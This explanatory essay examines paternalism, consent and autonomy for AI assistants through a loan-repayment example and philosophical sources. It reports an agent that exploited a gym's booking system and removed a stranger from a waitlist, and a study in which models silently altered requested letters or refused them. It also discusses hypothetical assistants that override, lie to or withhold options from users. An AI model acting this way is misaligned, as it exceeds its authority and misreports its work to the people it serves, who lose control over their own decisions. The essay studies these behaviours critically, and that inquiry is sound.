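# Autonomy and consent when an AI assistant thinks a user's plan is a poor one

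## What the assistant sees, what it infers and what it may do

People who use an AI assistant (any AI system that advises a user or acts for them, whether a chatbot, a software agent or a robot) sometimes follow a plan that looks worse than another available to them, and the assistant may have the figures that show this. How the assistant should respond is a question about paternalism, which means interfering with a person without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers have argued about paternalism mostly in relation to governments, doctors and families, but their distinctions also apply to software.

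Ana owes 1,000 euros on one loan at 0.5% interest a month and 4,000 euros on another at 2% a month. She has 250 euros a month to repay both, and neither lender sets a minimum payment. She pays the smaller loan first.

Paying off the small loan first costs Ana about 400 euros more than paying off the large one first. In the first month, the small loan accrues 5 euros in interest and the large one 80. If both lenders add interest just before she pays, she clears the small loan in month 5, when she owes about 4,180 euros on the large one. She makes her last payment in month 26, having paid about 6,390 euros in all. In the other order, she would clear the large loan in month 20 and the small one in month 24, for a total of about 5,990 euros. Most of the extra cost comes from her first few payments. If she switched to the large loan after one payment to the small one, she would still pay about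 95 euros more than she had to. After four payments, only about 13 euros remain on the small loan, so switching then would make little difference.

### Worse for which goal?

An assistant with access to Ana's bank account can see her payments but not her reasons for them. She may wrongly believe that the small loan has the higher interest rate, in which case it makes sense for her to pay it first. Or the small loan may be from her brother, and she wants to repay him before any bank. Or she may have meant to pay the large loan and picked the wrong payee. After the first payment, the bank record looks the same in all three cases.

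The assistant has to choose among these explanations by assistive inference, which means working out a user's goals, beliefs or needs from their behaviour in order to help them. The choice matters because the better of the two repayment orders depends on the user's goals.

| Goal attributed to Ana | Small loan first | Large loan first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as little as possible in total | about 6,390 euros | about 5,990 euros | Large loan first |
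| Be free of all debt soonest | month 26 | month 24 | Large loan first |
| Have only one loan left soonest | month 5 | month 20 | Small loan first |
| Repay her brother soonest | month 5 | month 24 | Small loan first |

An apparently suboptimal plan is one that scores worse than an available alternative by the goal the assistant attributes to the user. The attributed goal is an essential part of this definition. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it can't show whether Ana's plan is a poor one without an assumption about what she wants, and in this case the assistant makes that assumption.

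Her behaviour is some evidence about that. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), treated a person's voluntary choice as a sign that they find it desirable, or at least endurable. If Ana knows both rates and pays the small loan anyway, Mill's point supports the explanation involving the brother over the explanation that she made a mistake. If she has the rates wrong, her payments are much weaker evidence of what she would put up with.

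### From silence to override

The assistant has roughly six courses open to it, which run from the least intrusive to the most:

1. It stays silent. Ana pays her loans herself and hears nothing about the order.
2. It does what she asks. She tells it to send 250 euros a month to the small loan, and it sets up the payment without comment.
3. It gives information, such as the two rates, or the 400 euros that the other order would save.
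4. It makes an offer, meaning a proposal of help that takes effect only if the user accepts it. The assistant drafts a new schedule and Ana accepts or declines.
5. It changes a default. The assistant fills in the large loan as next month's payee, and Ana has to change it back if she wants the small one.
6. It acts for her and sends the money to the large loan. If she has not agreed, this is an override: acting against or in place of the user's choice without their agreement.

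The ranking depends on how much Ana must do to keep her own plan. If the assistant goes no further than an offer, she can carry on. If it changes a default, she has to notice the change and undo it, and if it overrides her, she may not find out until the money is gone.

The ranking is only rough, because the way information is worded can also push people toward a choice. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of patients who choose an operation more often when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. An assistant could accurately describe Ana's alternative as about 6% cheaper or her plan as throwing 400 euros away.

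Offers are already a selling point for commercial assistants. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports a case from OpenAI's launch in which an assistant noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The assistant prepared the invoice without being asked, but sent it only after the tester approved.

Defaults, by contrast, rely on people's tendency to leave things as they are. When employers enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out, saving goes up. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such arrangements nudges, changes to how a choice is presented that steer people predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. A nudge can still work when people know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment on end-of-life care in which a default kept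 its effect after people learned why someone had chosen it. An assistant that changes Ana's payee could therefore tell her so, probably with little loss of effect.

What the assistant may do depends largely on what Ana has already delegated to it. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* argues that a request to organise someone's finances does not authorise moving their money, which seems right for Ana. If she had asked the assistant to repay her loans in whatever order costs least, sending 250 euros to the large one would carry out her instruction. The same transfer would be an override if she had only asked it to "keep an eye on my debts".

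### What an override takes away

Autonomy is a person's control over their own life, guided by their own values and judgment. Agency is a person's capacity to form intentions and bring about results by acting on them. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, which for Ana includes both the 400 euros and her relationship with her brother. Consent is agreement, and it is valid only when the person is able to decide, understands what they are agreeing to and is under no pressure.

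Autonomy, agency and welfare can change separately. Suppose Ana has the rates the wrong way round. Dworkin doubts that this kind of ignorance makes a choice less autonomous, since someone who picks a medicine on inaccurate information and stays ill has arguably still made his own choice. By that reasoning, Ana is as autonomous as anyone, but she has less agency because her actions don't bring about the result she wants. Telling her the correct rates would restore that agency. Silently rerouting the money would get her the cheaper result without her deciding on it, so her welfare might rise while she has less control over her finances than before.

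A person's good may already include making their own decisions. If it does, Dworkin observes, whether interference has left someone better off is partly a moral question. A loan calculator can't settle that question, and the 400 euros can't simply be weighed against the lost autonomy as if autonomy were separate from the person's good.

### When help is paternalism

Dworkin proposes three conditions for saying that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something or by leaving it undone:

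- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the party acts without the other's consent;
- the party acts only because of a belief that this will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

A transfer to the large loan, made for Ana's sake but without her agreement, meets all three conditions. The second holds even if she never objected, because Dworkin distinguishes acting without consent from acting against it, and a person who doesn't know what is happening has not consented. The condition about motive needs some adapting for software, and can be read as referring to the objective by which the system selected the transfer. If the assistant's maker earned a commission from Ana's bank on early repayments, the transfer would no longer be purely for her good, and so no longer purely paternalistic, but that would hardly make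 it better.

Telling Ana the rates doesn't meet the first condition, because it doesn't interfere with her liberty any more than a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's. An offer doesn't meet it either, and silence usually doesn't. But if Ana asks which loan costs more and the assistant withholds the answer to spare her the worry, that is as paternalistic as the transfer.

The changed payee is harder to judge. Dworkin suggests a limited test, under which a nudge limits a person's autonomy if they would have rejected its influence, and so escaped it, had they been aware of it. If Ana made a mistake, she would be glad of the new payee, but if she is repaying her brother, she would switch it back as soon as she saw it. The assistant doesn't know which is true, so it can't tell whether the default interferes with her.

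Whether paternalism is ever acceptable is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on two distinctions. Writers often frame them in terms of the state, but they also apply to private parties if paternalism is understood in what Dworkin calls the broad sense.

Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only to check or ensure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes a version from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let the state prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is. For Ana, the temporary intervention might be holding her payment for an hour and asking her about it. If she slipped, or had the rates wrong, the question reveals the mistake. If she replies that the money is for her brother,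 the payment goes through without further questions. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop her even after that answer.

The other distinction is between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would interfere only with a person's mistaken means, while a strong paternalist would also interfere with mistaken ends. Dworkin gives the example of two people about to jump out of a window, one because he expects to float down and the other because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The weak paternalist may restrain only the first. Correcting the order of Ana's repayments is weak paternalism if she wants to pay as little as possible. If she wants her brother repaid first, only a strong paternalist could reroute the money, reasoning that she ought to care less about her brother and more about interest.

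The two distinctions can give opposite answers, though people often conflate them. Suppose Ana knows both rates and wants to pay as little as possible, but leaves the standing order on the small loan because she can't be bothered to change it. A weak paternalist may step in because her means defeat her end, but a soft paternalist may not, because her choice is informed and voluntary.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two ways a person's value judgments may be mistaken. They may fail a standard inside her own evaluative outlook, including what her "true" or "ideal" self would endorse, or a standard wholly outside it. Perhaps Ana, thinking it over calmly, would agree that her brother can wait. Interfering on that ground is internal paternalism, and it looks more respectful than imposing a banker's priorities on her. It is also easy to abuse, because an assistant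 can observe Ana's payments and ask her questions but cannot observe her ideal self. Almost any goal it attributes to her could pass for what she would want on reflection.

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for a warning. He argues that anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall in the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks people should only warn him, since only he can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

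The extra cost to Ana falls on the certain side of this line, because the 400 euros follow from the rates. But the assistant has time to warn her. It could send a message before the first payment, and even after a month's delay she could still save most of the money. Mill's argument for seizing the man also depends on what the man wants, and the assistant can't be certain what Ana wants. She may be quite willing to pay 400 euros to do right by her brother. Mill's reasoning does support telling her about the cost. He defended warning labels on poisons on the ground that a buyer cannot wish not to know what he has bought, and the same reasoning plausibly applies to a rate of 2% a month.

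### Assistants that speak first

All this has become pressing because in 2026 companies began to sell assistants that do not wait for a question. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations, on 29 September. A month later dots began to text some users unprompted. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots will learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask", using financial information if the user allows it. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes a similar agent, which starts with the user's existing memory from the Claude app and sends a briefing every morning. Both companies also describe limits. A dot doing unprompted research may read connected sources and keep notes but not send messages or change anything, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots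 Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Duet asks before it makes a payment, according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*. These accounts describe how the products are meant to behave, and Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports. Even within these limits, an assistant could read Ana's statements, settle on a goal for her and write to her about it before she had asked anything. She might not be able to check what goal it had chosen, because Search Engine Journal found that at launch users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories.

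There are roughly four positions on what such an assistant should do. The first is that it should help only with the user's consent, so nothing about Ana's repayments changes until she agrees. The second is that it should say plainly what is wrong with the plan, including the 400 euros, and then respect her decision. The third is that it should work towards the goal it thinks she has, which may mean departing from her instructions when they seem to defeat that goal. The fourth is that it should leave her goal alone and give her more options, for instance by keeping both repayment orders open for as long as possible.

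## First position: help only with the user's consent

Under a consent rule, the assistant can be right about Ana's arithmetic and still lack permission to act on it. Two separate arguments support the rule, one from philosophers about what makes paternalism wrong and one from AI safety researchers about what a machine should do when it can only guess what people want.

### A right over one's own good

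The philosopher Jonathan Parry (2026) defends the rule in *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*. According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, he argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, which is structurally similar to people's right to control how others may use their bodies and property. Van Oosterum, a critic of the view, explains in *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) that to use someone's good is to justify an act by pointing out that it benefits them. Someone who borrows Ana's car without asking wrongs her even if he returns it washed and with a full tank. By Parry's reasoning, someone who reroutes her money without asking, to save her 400 euros, does the same kind of wrong.

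The wording of this right has changed. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Parry (2024) described the trespass as benefiting people against their will. LSE's summary of the published paper describes it as benefiting them "without adequately consulting" their will. Ana has never considered that the assistant might reorder her payments, so only the later wording clearly covers a silent transfer.

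Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) describes an almost identical case. Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. He would be very upset to find out, but he has never imagined that anyone might do this, so she isn't going against any wish of his. In another version, Ernest would love her to do this without consulting him, because he is too embarrassed to ask. Sabina pays without considering what he wants, and matches his wishes by luck. Groll finds a paternalistic attitude in both versions, so he places the fault in how Sabina decides rather than in whether the result suits Ernest.

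Groll compares two hospital patients who both need a feeding tube and both refuse the operation. Bob understands the procedure and thinks it isn't worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't grasp the risks and benefits. Someone else has to decide for Carl, and may well decide against surgery because he opposes it so strongly that forcing it on him would do more harm than good. Carl's will is then what Groll calls substantially decisive, meaning that it counts as part of what is good for him and happens to outweigh everything else. Bob's will is structurally decisive. His refusal works like an order that only he can give, so what would be good for him is irrelevant to what the doctor may do.

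A doctor can wrongly treat the decision as hers even while doing what Bob wants. If she tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, Bob can reply that the decision wasn't hers to make.

Software can make the same error. Suppose an assistant picks the repayment order that scores highest for Ana's welfare, but adds a bonus worth 500 euros to any order she chose herself. It leaves her plan alone because switching would save only 400 euros. If the interest on the large loan rose until switching saved 600, it would move the money. Her will was only substantially decisive all along, but she could not have learned this from the assistant's behaviour until the rate changed.

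On the account Groll prefers, paternalism towards a competent adult is impermissible when the paternalist acts partly because they believe the other person is likely to fail to use their capacity for sound judgment. An assistant that steps in because it has classified Ana's plan as a mistake comes close to doing this. But Groll admits that he hasn't explained why acting on such a belief is wrong when the belief is justified. An explanation would need an account of what makes autonomy valuable, which he defers.

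### Can a refusal cancel a person's welfare?

Bob's refusal gives his doctor what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on some other reason. Van Oosterum thinks that views built on such reasons forbid too much. His test case, adapted from Arneson, is Tom, a competent adult who wants to end his life over a disappointment such as not getting a job, and who knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum expects most people to agree that others may stop him. But if Tom's refusal means that his welfare can't justify what others do, they can't justify stopping him for his own good. Either they act wrongly, which is hard to accept, or they act for some reason other than Tom's welfare, and then they are not being paternalistic. Neither option fits the common view that paternalism is generally wrong but sometimes justified.

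One reply draws on the philosopher David Owens. Someone who helps a road accident victim, and so breaks a promise to meet a friend, wrongs the friend but does the right thing. Perhaps those who stop Tom also wrong him justifiably. Van Oosterum answers that the promise-breaker has a good reason for breaking the promise, whereas on Parry's view Tom's refusal has disabled the only reason for stopping him.

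Van Oosterum's notes report two ways Parry has suggested to avoid this problem. One is to claim that using Tom's welfare as a reason wrongs him, without adding that the reason loses its force. The other is to let people exclude only a certain amount or proportion of their welfare. The first seems better, because the second needs a threshold and any threshold looks arbitrary. Van Oosterum complains that the first makes the view less distinctive, but it still counts the interference as a trespass, and an emergency can justify a trespass. Van Oosterum's dilemma also may not apply to the published paper, because he was answering an unpublished draft. In his 2024 abstract, Parry still held that others may not justify their actions by benefits a person has rejected. LSE's summary of the 2026 paper doesn't repeat the claim, though that alone doesn't show that he gave it up.

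Van Oosterum would instead weigh welfare against autonomy case by case. The reason to interfere gets stronger as more welfare is at stake, and weaker relative to autonomy as the choice matters more to the person. His method would probably also protect Ana's plan, since 400 euros is modest and repaying her brother may matter to her a great deal. But weighing requires knowing how much the choice matters to her, and her bank record doesn't show that. A friend who has known Tom for years can try to judge what matters to him, but an assistant with a few months of statements is mostly guessing, so a flat rule may suit assistants even if van Oosterum is right about people.

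### A robot that waits

A 2019 proposal in AI safety research builds a rule of this kind into a machine. The usual plan for making a machine helpful, called value learning, is to have it work out what people value and then bring about as much of that as possible. The proposal describes an alternative, beginning with two thought experiments.

In the first case, a golem suffers at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain might kill it, while someone who cares about preferences would not. In the second, a confused golem hates every moment and would prefer to die, but cannot admit this to itself and believes it loves life. Someone who ranks hidden preferences above stated ones has a reason to kill it. Someone who respects its autonomy lets it live, and may talk to it about what it wants but does not try to persuade it to want death. Ana's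 situation is a much milder version of this if the assistant has concluded that, deep down, she would rather have the 400 euros.

The household robot in the proposal does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants it to do something and understands what would follow. It also waits until the owner has read the instruction booklet. It may ask what a command means or warn about the consequences only if the owner has agreed to such discussions. If the owner hasn't agreed, it will often fail to carry out a command and give no explanation. The owner can also invite it to a broader conversation about working together, in which it asks what the owner likes and finds difficult and suggests ways to help. Even then, it doesn't choose its questions to extract as much information as possible, because a person who agrees to talk about chores doesn't expect to be interrogated about their private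 life.

This position relies on an admittedly rough definition of informed consent. A person gives informed consent to X if they want X and understand the consequences of the AI doing X, where X is something like a probability distribution over the plans the AI might carry out. The definition includes probabilities because an instruction rarely specifies a single plan. If Ana asks the assistant to clear her debts as cheaply as it can, it will most likely transfer 250 euros a month to the large loan. It might also ask the bank for a lower rate or, less probably, apply for a new loan to replace the old one. Before the assistant starts, Ana has to be content with this whole range of plans and know roughly what it includes.

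### What Ana would have to hear and answer

Consent first requires capacity, which means Ana must be able to make this particular decision. Groll notes that competence is always specific to an issue, so someone who couldn't manage an investment fund may still be able to choose which loan to pay first. A poor choice doesn't prove incapacity either. If it did, Bob's refusal would put him in Carl's position. The assistant could ask Ana to explain in her own words what the switch would do to each loan. If she couldn't follow it even after a simpler explanation, her agreement would not count as consent.

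She would need to know both interest rates and the 400 euros. She would also need to know, though it is less welcome, that if the small loan is from her brother, the cheaper order makes him wait until month 24 instead of month 5. The assistant should also state its assumption that she wants to pay as little as possible.

Pressure can make an agreement involuntary even when it is explicit and fully informed. To keep Ana's choice voluntary, the assistant should make refusing as easy as accepting and tell her that it will still help with everything else if she declines. It should ask whether she wants to make the change and whether anyone is pressuring her. If she says no, it should not keep asking.

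The user must agree to the means as well as the goal. In August 2026, The Indian Express reported that an Australian man had asked an AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had agreed to the goal but had never authorised the agent to use any means necessary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such assistants as systems that plan and act for a user "in line with the user's expectations", and few people who ask for help with a waiting list expect the assistant to remove someone else from it. Even the man's permission would not have been enough, since he could not consent for the person who lost a place.

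An assistant trying to pay as little as possible could likewise borrow in Ana's name or tell her brother she is short of money. It would have to ask which accounts it may use, whether it may borrow or write to anyone, and how much money it may move without checking with her.

An assistant has to observe Ana to learn what she consents to, so it starts watching her before it knows whether it may. The robot proposal relies on prominent warnings on the packaging to make it likely that the owner accepts being watched, and the robot may shut itself off if it infers that the owner has not understood. Warnings are a weak basis for consent because people often ignore them, as they do cookie notices. Ana would need to be told which accounts the assistant reads, what it has concluded about her goals, and how she can correct or delete those conclusions. OpenAI's dots fell short of this at launch, when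 users could not view or edit individual memories.

Some inferences are intrusive in themselves. If the assistant guesses from a surname that the small loan comes from a relative and asks Ana about it, she will learn from the question that it has been drawing conclusions about her family. The robot is cautious here and may have to avoid such a topic unless the owner brings it up.

### When the user changes her mind

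Consent that Ana could never withdraw would bind her to what she wanted in January. She would have to know how to stop the schedule and how late she could recall a payment. The Indian Express cites guidance, co-written by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni, that lists editing, pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's actions as ways for users to keep control. Ana may not be able to reverse a repayment, because the lender has no obvious reason to send it back.

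The assistant's memory can also interfere with following a new instruction. Suppose Ana has told it for months that her brother comes first, then one day asks it to pay the bank instead. In the October preprint *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied conflicts of this kind between a new instruction and an earlier direction. In one experiment, six language models each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee named Alex. The executive then asked for a document that contradicted the earlier conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back when the executive had defended the removal throughout.

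The models produced the requested document in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. In another 36, they described the stock market listing as merely paused or delayed, and in the other 45 they withheld the email or refused.

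Yang then tested what people do with altered letters. The 360 participants managed an imaginary investment, wrote a letter promoting it with an assistant's help, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant followed a different script for each group. In one group of 60, it wrote the letter as requested, and 53 people sent it. In another group of 60, it wrote one that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference. In that group, 45 people sent the suspension letter and 7 sent a real cancellation. Of those 45, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The two groups gave the assistant similarly low ratings for how much it questioned their decision.

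The other 34 said that suspension was now what they wanted. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have noticed the change and accepted it. Participants also could not edit the letter, and it had no real consequences. Even so, the result casts doubt on a common form of consent, the approval of a finished document. If Ana taps "approve" under a payment schedule, that is poor evidence that she agrees to its contents. Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user about any material departure from their decision separately from the document, and get explicit approval for it.

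An assistant may sometimes be right to follow a user's earlier instruction over a later one. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture and told an assistant at the start not to produce complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Ana could similarly ask the assistant to hold her to the cheaper order whenever she wavers. They would then need to agree on a way for her to cancel that rule, because otherwise the assistant could not tell wavering from a change of mind.

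### What can go without saying

Even with all these conditions, the robot proposal rejects requiring explicit consent to every step. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in coffee should add the cream without asking. If it needed explicit consent for everything, the owner would have to approve each movement of its arm. Ana would have to approve the login, each balance the assistant read and every cent it rounded, and she would probably soon be pressing "yes" without reading.

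Asking can also deter people from carrying out their plans. In one of Yang's groups, the assistant first asked whether people wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead. About 61% went on to send the cancellation letter, compared with 88% of the group whose assistant just wrote it. Yang concludes that systems should pause to ask only when the stakes are high enough to justify it.

So the position needs inferred consent, which is agreement concluded from context or behaviour rather than stated. People rely on it all the time. Groll suggests that friends who buy each other presents act on tacit permission, which lapses if the giver insists on presents that the other hates. Consent doesn't require words, since a glance can be enough in the right context, and a "yes" spoken under duress doesn't count.

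Inferred consent may cover whatever Ana would expect as part of carrying out her request. If she asks for 250 euros a month to go to the large loan, the assistant can infer that it may check her balance first, or send the money a day early when the bank is about to close for a holiday. It cannot infer from her past payments that she agrees to a new order of repayment, because inferred consent covers only the details of a request she has made, and she has not asked to change the order. A prediction that she would agree if asked is not consent either, because she has not yet agreed. When a step is costly or hard to undo, explicit consent is worth getting because it leaves less room for misunderstanding.

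### How much the assistant has to know

Under the consent rule, the assistant still has to work out what Ana wants. It needs to know what she wants to tell whether she has agreed, and what she believes to tell whether her agreement is informed. She may agree just as readily if she has the two interest rates the wrong way round. According to the 2019 proposal itself, the approach is likely to run into essentially the same conceptual problems as value learning, if not more, and it doesn't help with the fact that people are not fully rational.

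According to the proposal, the same inferences do less damage when a machine uses them to decide whether it has permission. A value learner that misreads Ana pursues the wrong outcome as effectively as it can. A critic of the proposal objected that a good value learner would discover that people value autonomy, so nobody needs to build in respect for it. The reply was that built-in respect for autonomy is a safeguard in case value learning goes wrong. It guards against a machine that grants a wish in a form the person never imagined, because the person must understand what they are asking for. It also guards against a machine that changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, because that usually involves fooling people.

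The reply is persuasive within limits, and the consent question has the added advantage of being narrower. Ana can say in one word whether she agrees to send this month's 250 euros to the bank, but she would struggle to give a complete account of what she wants from her money. The assistant can still wrongly infer that she agrees and override her, or wrongly infer that she doesn't and wait. A month's wait at the start costs her about 95 euros. Requiring consent means accepting some needless waiting in order to have fewer overrides. That is a good trade-off when the loss is 95 euros, but a much worse one when delay would be ruinous.

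The other main difficulty is that nobody understands all the consequences of an action. A robot that goes out for bananas disturbs the air slightly, and so in time affects which hurricanes strike which cities, yet its owner has still consented to the shopping trip. Under the proposal, the robot needs separate consent only for significant consequences that it can foresee and the person would not expect. If it could foresee that walking to the shop in a particular way would cause hurricanes and wreck the economy, it would have to ask first. Similarly, Ana needs to know whether early repayment triggers a fee, but not how her bank books the interest.

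It is hard to say in general how large an unexpected consequence has to be before it needs separate consent. Researchers face a similar problem when they design impact measures, which score how much an action changes the world. The proposal notes the similarity but does not solve the problem. For a decision like Ana's, a checklist of fees, delays and effects on other people would probably be enough, but it would not help with consequences that people cannot understand. The proposal leaves open whether a machine should then simply act on its best estimate of their preferences.

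Requiring other people's consent is also a problem, because almost any action affects someone, and a machine that needed everyone's agreement could do almost nothing. The proposal tentatively suggests asking only the people an action has an impact on. That would have protected the person on the gym's waiting list, but taken literally, it would also let Ana's brother veto the order in which she repays her debts.

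Another problem with the strictest version of the rule is that the robot explains nothing until its owner agrees to a discussion. If Ana has the rates the wrong way round, she has no reason to ask about them, so an assistant that waits for an invitation can follow the rule and still let her lose 400 euros. Groll's view of Bob is less strict. The doctor can't operate on him after he refuses, but she can still try to change his mind. An assistant that needed consent to act but not to speak could tell Ana both rates before her first payment.

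## Second position: say what is wrong with the plan, then respect the decision

On the second position, the assistant tells Ana both interest rates before her first payment and explains that her order of repayment will cost her an extra 400 euros. If she says she wants to keep her order, it sends the 250 euros to the small loan. A friend who was good with money would probably do much the same. The harder questions are why telling Ana this doesn't wrong her when moving the money would, and how much an adviser can add to the figures before the advice becomes a way of deciding for her.

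### From Mill to Feinberg

Mill thought that a person's own good never justifies compelling him, though it is a good reason to remonstrate, reason, persuade or entreat. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) finds two accounts in Mill of what a paternalist interferes with: a person's liberty to act as she wants, or her will insofar as it responds to reasons. The second would explain why Mill rules out compulsion but lets people argue. The two accounts differ on whether the assistant interferes with Ana if it lies to her. She can still pay whichever loan she likes, so her liberty is arguably intact, but the assistant has influenced her without giving her a good reason.

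Under Feinberg's soft paternalism, others may inform someone or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must then respect whatever that person voluntarily chooses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin presents this as a rule that people might accept in advance. People have some reason to accept it, since they sometimes get facts wrong.

Mill's list doesn't settle how long a person may keep entreating someone. Feinberg's rule requires others not to interfere with the choice, but they could follow it and still keep talking about the choice.

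### Three powers of choice

Cholbi develops the idea that paternalism targets the will. On his account, paternalists substitute their own judgment for another person's because they think theirs is better, but they need not realise that they think this. That makes the account easier to apply to software, although an assistant may have no attitudes at all.

To explain why some paternalism is worse than other paternalism, Cholbi divides practical reasoning into three powers:

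- Recognition is the power to see an option as at least minimally worth choosing.
- Discrimination is the power to weigh those options and settle on some of them as ends.
- Satisfaction is the power to find the means to those ends and carry them out.

Ana uses recognition when she realizes that she could repay her brother first or keep the interest down. She uses discrimination to decide which matters more, and satisfaction to get the money into the right account.

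Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could interfere with recognition by trying for years to keep alcohol out of his sight, choosing restaurants that don't serve it and changing the channel during advertisements, so that drinking never strikes him as worth doing. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers, so that he considers drinking and rejects it. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could interfere only with satisfaction by concealing that a hard-drinking friend rang to invite him out.

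Cholbi considers interfering with recognition the worst and interfering with satisfaction the least bad. One reason is that the powers are nested: what people recognise as options limits what they can choose, and what they choose determines what counts as carrying out that choice well. The mother who hides alcohol shapes her son's decision and everything that follows from it, whereas if she conceals the call, she at least serves an aim he chose himself. The other reason concerns trust. Concealing the call shows modest doubt that he will keep to his decision, exaggerating the dangers shows doubt that he can weigh them, and hiding alcohol shows doubt that he is fit to consider the question at all.

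The benefit needed to justify an interference therefore depends on the power it affects. If saving Ana 400 euros justified hiding an option from her, it would also justify a smaller interference with how she carries out her plan, but the reverse doesn't hold. The ranking compares only interferences with the same end, and only by how wrong they are as paternalism. Cholbi grants that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how good it is, even though the lie affects a more basic power.

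Cholbi considers the objection to his own account that some people are bad with money and that a paternalist may have good evidence of it. He answers that respecting someone's will means treating it as authoritative because it is hers. People can misuse any power to choose, so respect that lapsed with every mistake would be worth little. He compares this duty of respect to a judge's duty to set aside hearsay. The duty of respect applies only to people above a minimum level of competence, and Cholbi admits that it can be hard to tell whether someone falls below it.

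Suppose the assistant can see that Ana has paid several late fees this year. By Cholbi's reasoning, it may use the interest rates to advise her but may not treat the late fees as permission to take over. It could probably still use the late fees to decide that a reminder would be useful, because a reminder leaves all three powers with her.

For the same reason, offering arguments is usually not paternalistic. An adviser who sincerely hopes to convince Ana with the figures must assume that she can follow them, and gives her a chance to show it. Cholbi treats this only as evidence of respect, since a person might argue with someone merely because it is easier than tricking them.

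### Four messages to Ana

Suppose the assistant is trying to get Ana to pay the large loan first. Cholbi's account would rank these four messages from least to most paternalistic:

1. "The large loan charges 2% a month and the small one 0.5%. Paying the large one first would save you about 400 euros. Which would you like to pay?" This gives her reasons and leaves the decision to her, so it isn't paternalistic.
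2. "The small loan isn't accepting payments today, so I suggest paying the large one." This is a lie. If Ana has already decided to pay as little as possible and keeps forgetting to change the payee, it interferes with satisfaction.
3. "Paying the small loan first will keep you in debt for years longer." The real difference is two months. The exaggeration interferes with discrimination, because it distorts how she weighs the two orders.
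4. "You could put all 250 euros into the large loan, or put in 200 and keep 50 in reserve." Ana has asked what her options are, and the assistant has deliberately left out paying the small loan first. This interferes with recognition.

The message that leaves out an option is the most paternalistic of the four, even though it contains no false statement. It may not be the worst overall, since lying is wrong for other reasons too. It would probably fail with Ana, who is unlikely to forget her own brother, but it could easily work on someone who had never heard of the missing option.

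The ranking also holds only if the assistant is right about her goal. If she has decided to repay her brother first, the lie about the small loan thwarts that decision, and Cholbi's reason for judging the lie less harshly no longer applies.

An offer can also be paternalistic. Cholbi's example is bribing someone to do something for his own good. Suppose Ana's assistant offers her three free months of its premium service if she switches loans, purely because it thinks she should. She now has a reason to switch that has nothing to do with the interest rates. Such offers show some disregard for the other person's ability to judge the matter on its merits, though Cholbi thinks they may be justified, and they seem to him to involve no other wrong. An offer to draft a new schedule adds no unrelated reason, so it avoids this objection.

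Refusing to help can be a mild form of the same thing. Cholbi mentions a friend who tries to make him thriftier by insisting that he give her no birthday presents. An assistant that declined, for Ana's own good, to pay the small loan would be acting similarly. She could still make the payment herself, but if the assistant's job is to make her payments, respecting her decision surely includes making this one.

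### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers have written versions of this position into their rules. *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is central to their training. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude "can voice its concerns" but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also point out other bugs it notices, because the programmer probably wants the whole program to work, but it doesn't necessarily have to fix them. By analogy, it should mention the interest rates if it notices them while setting up Ana's payment.

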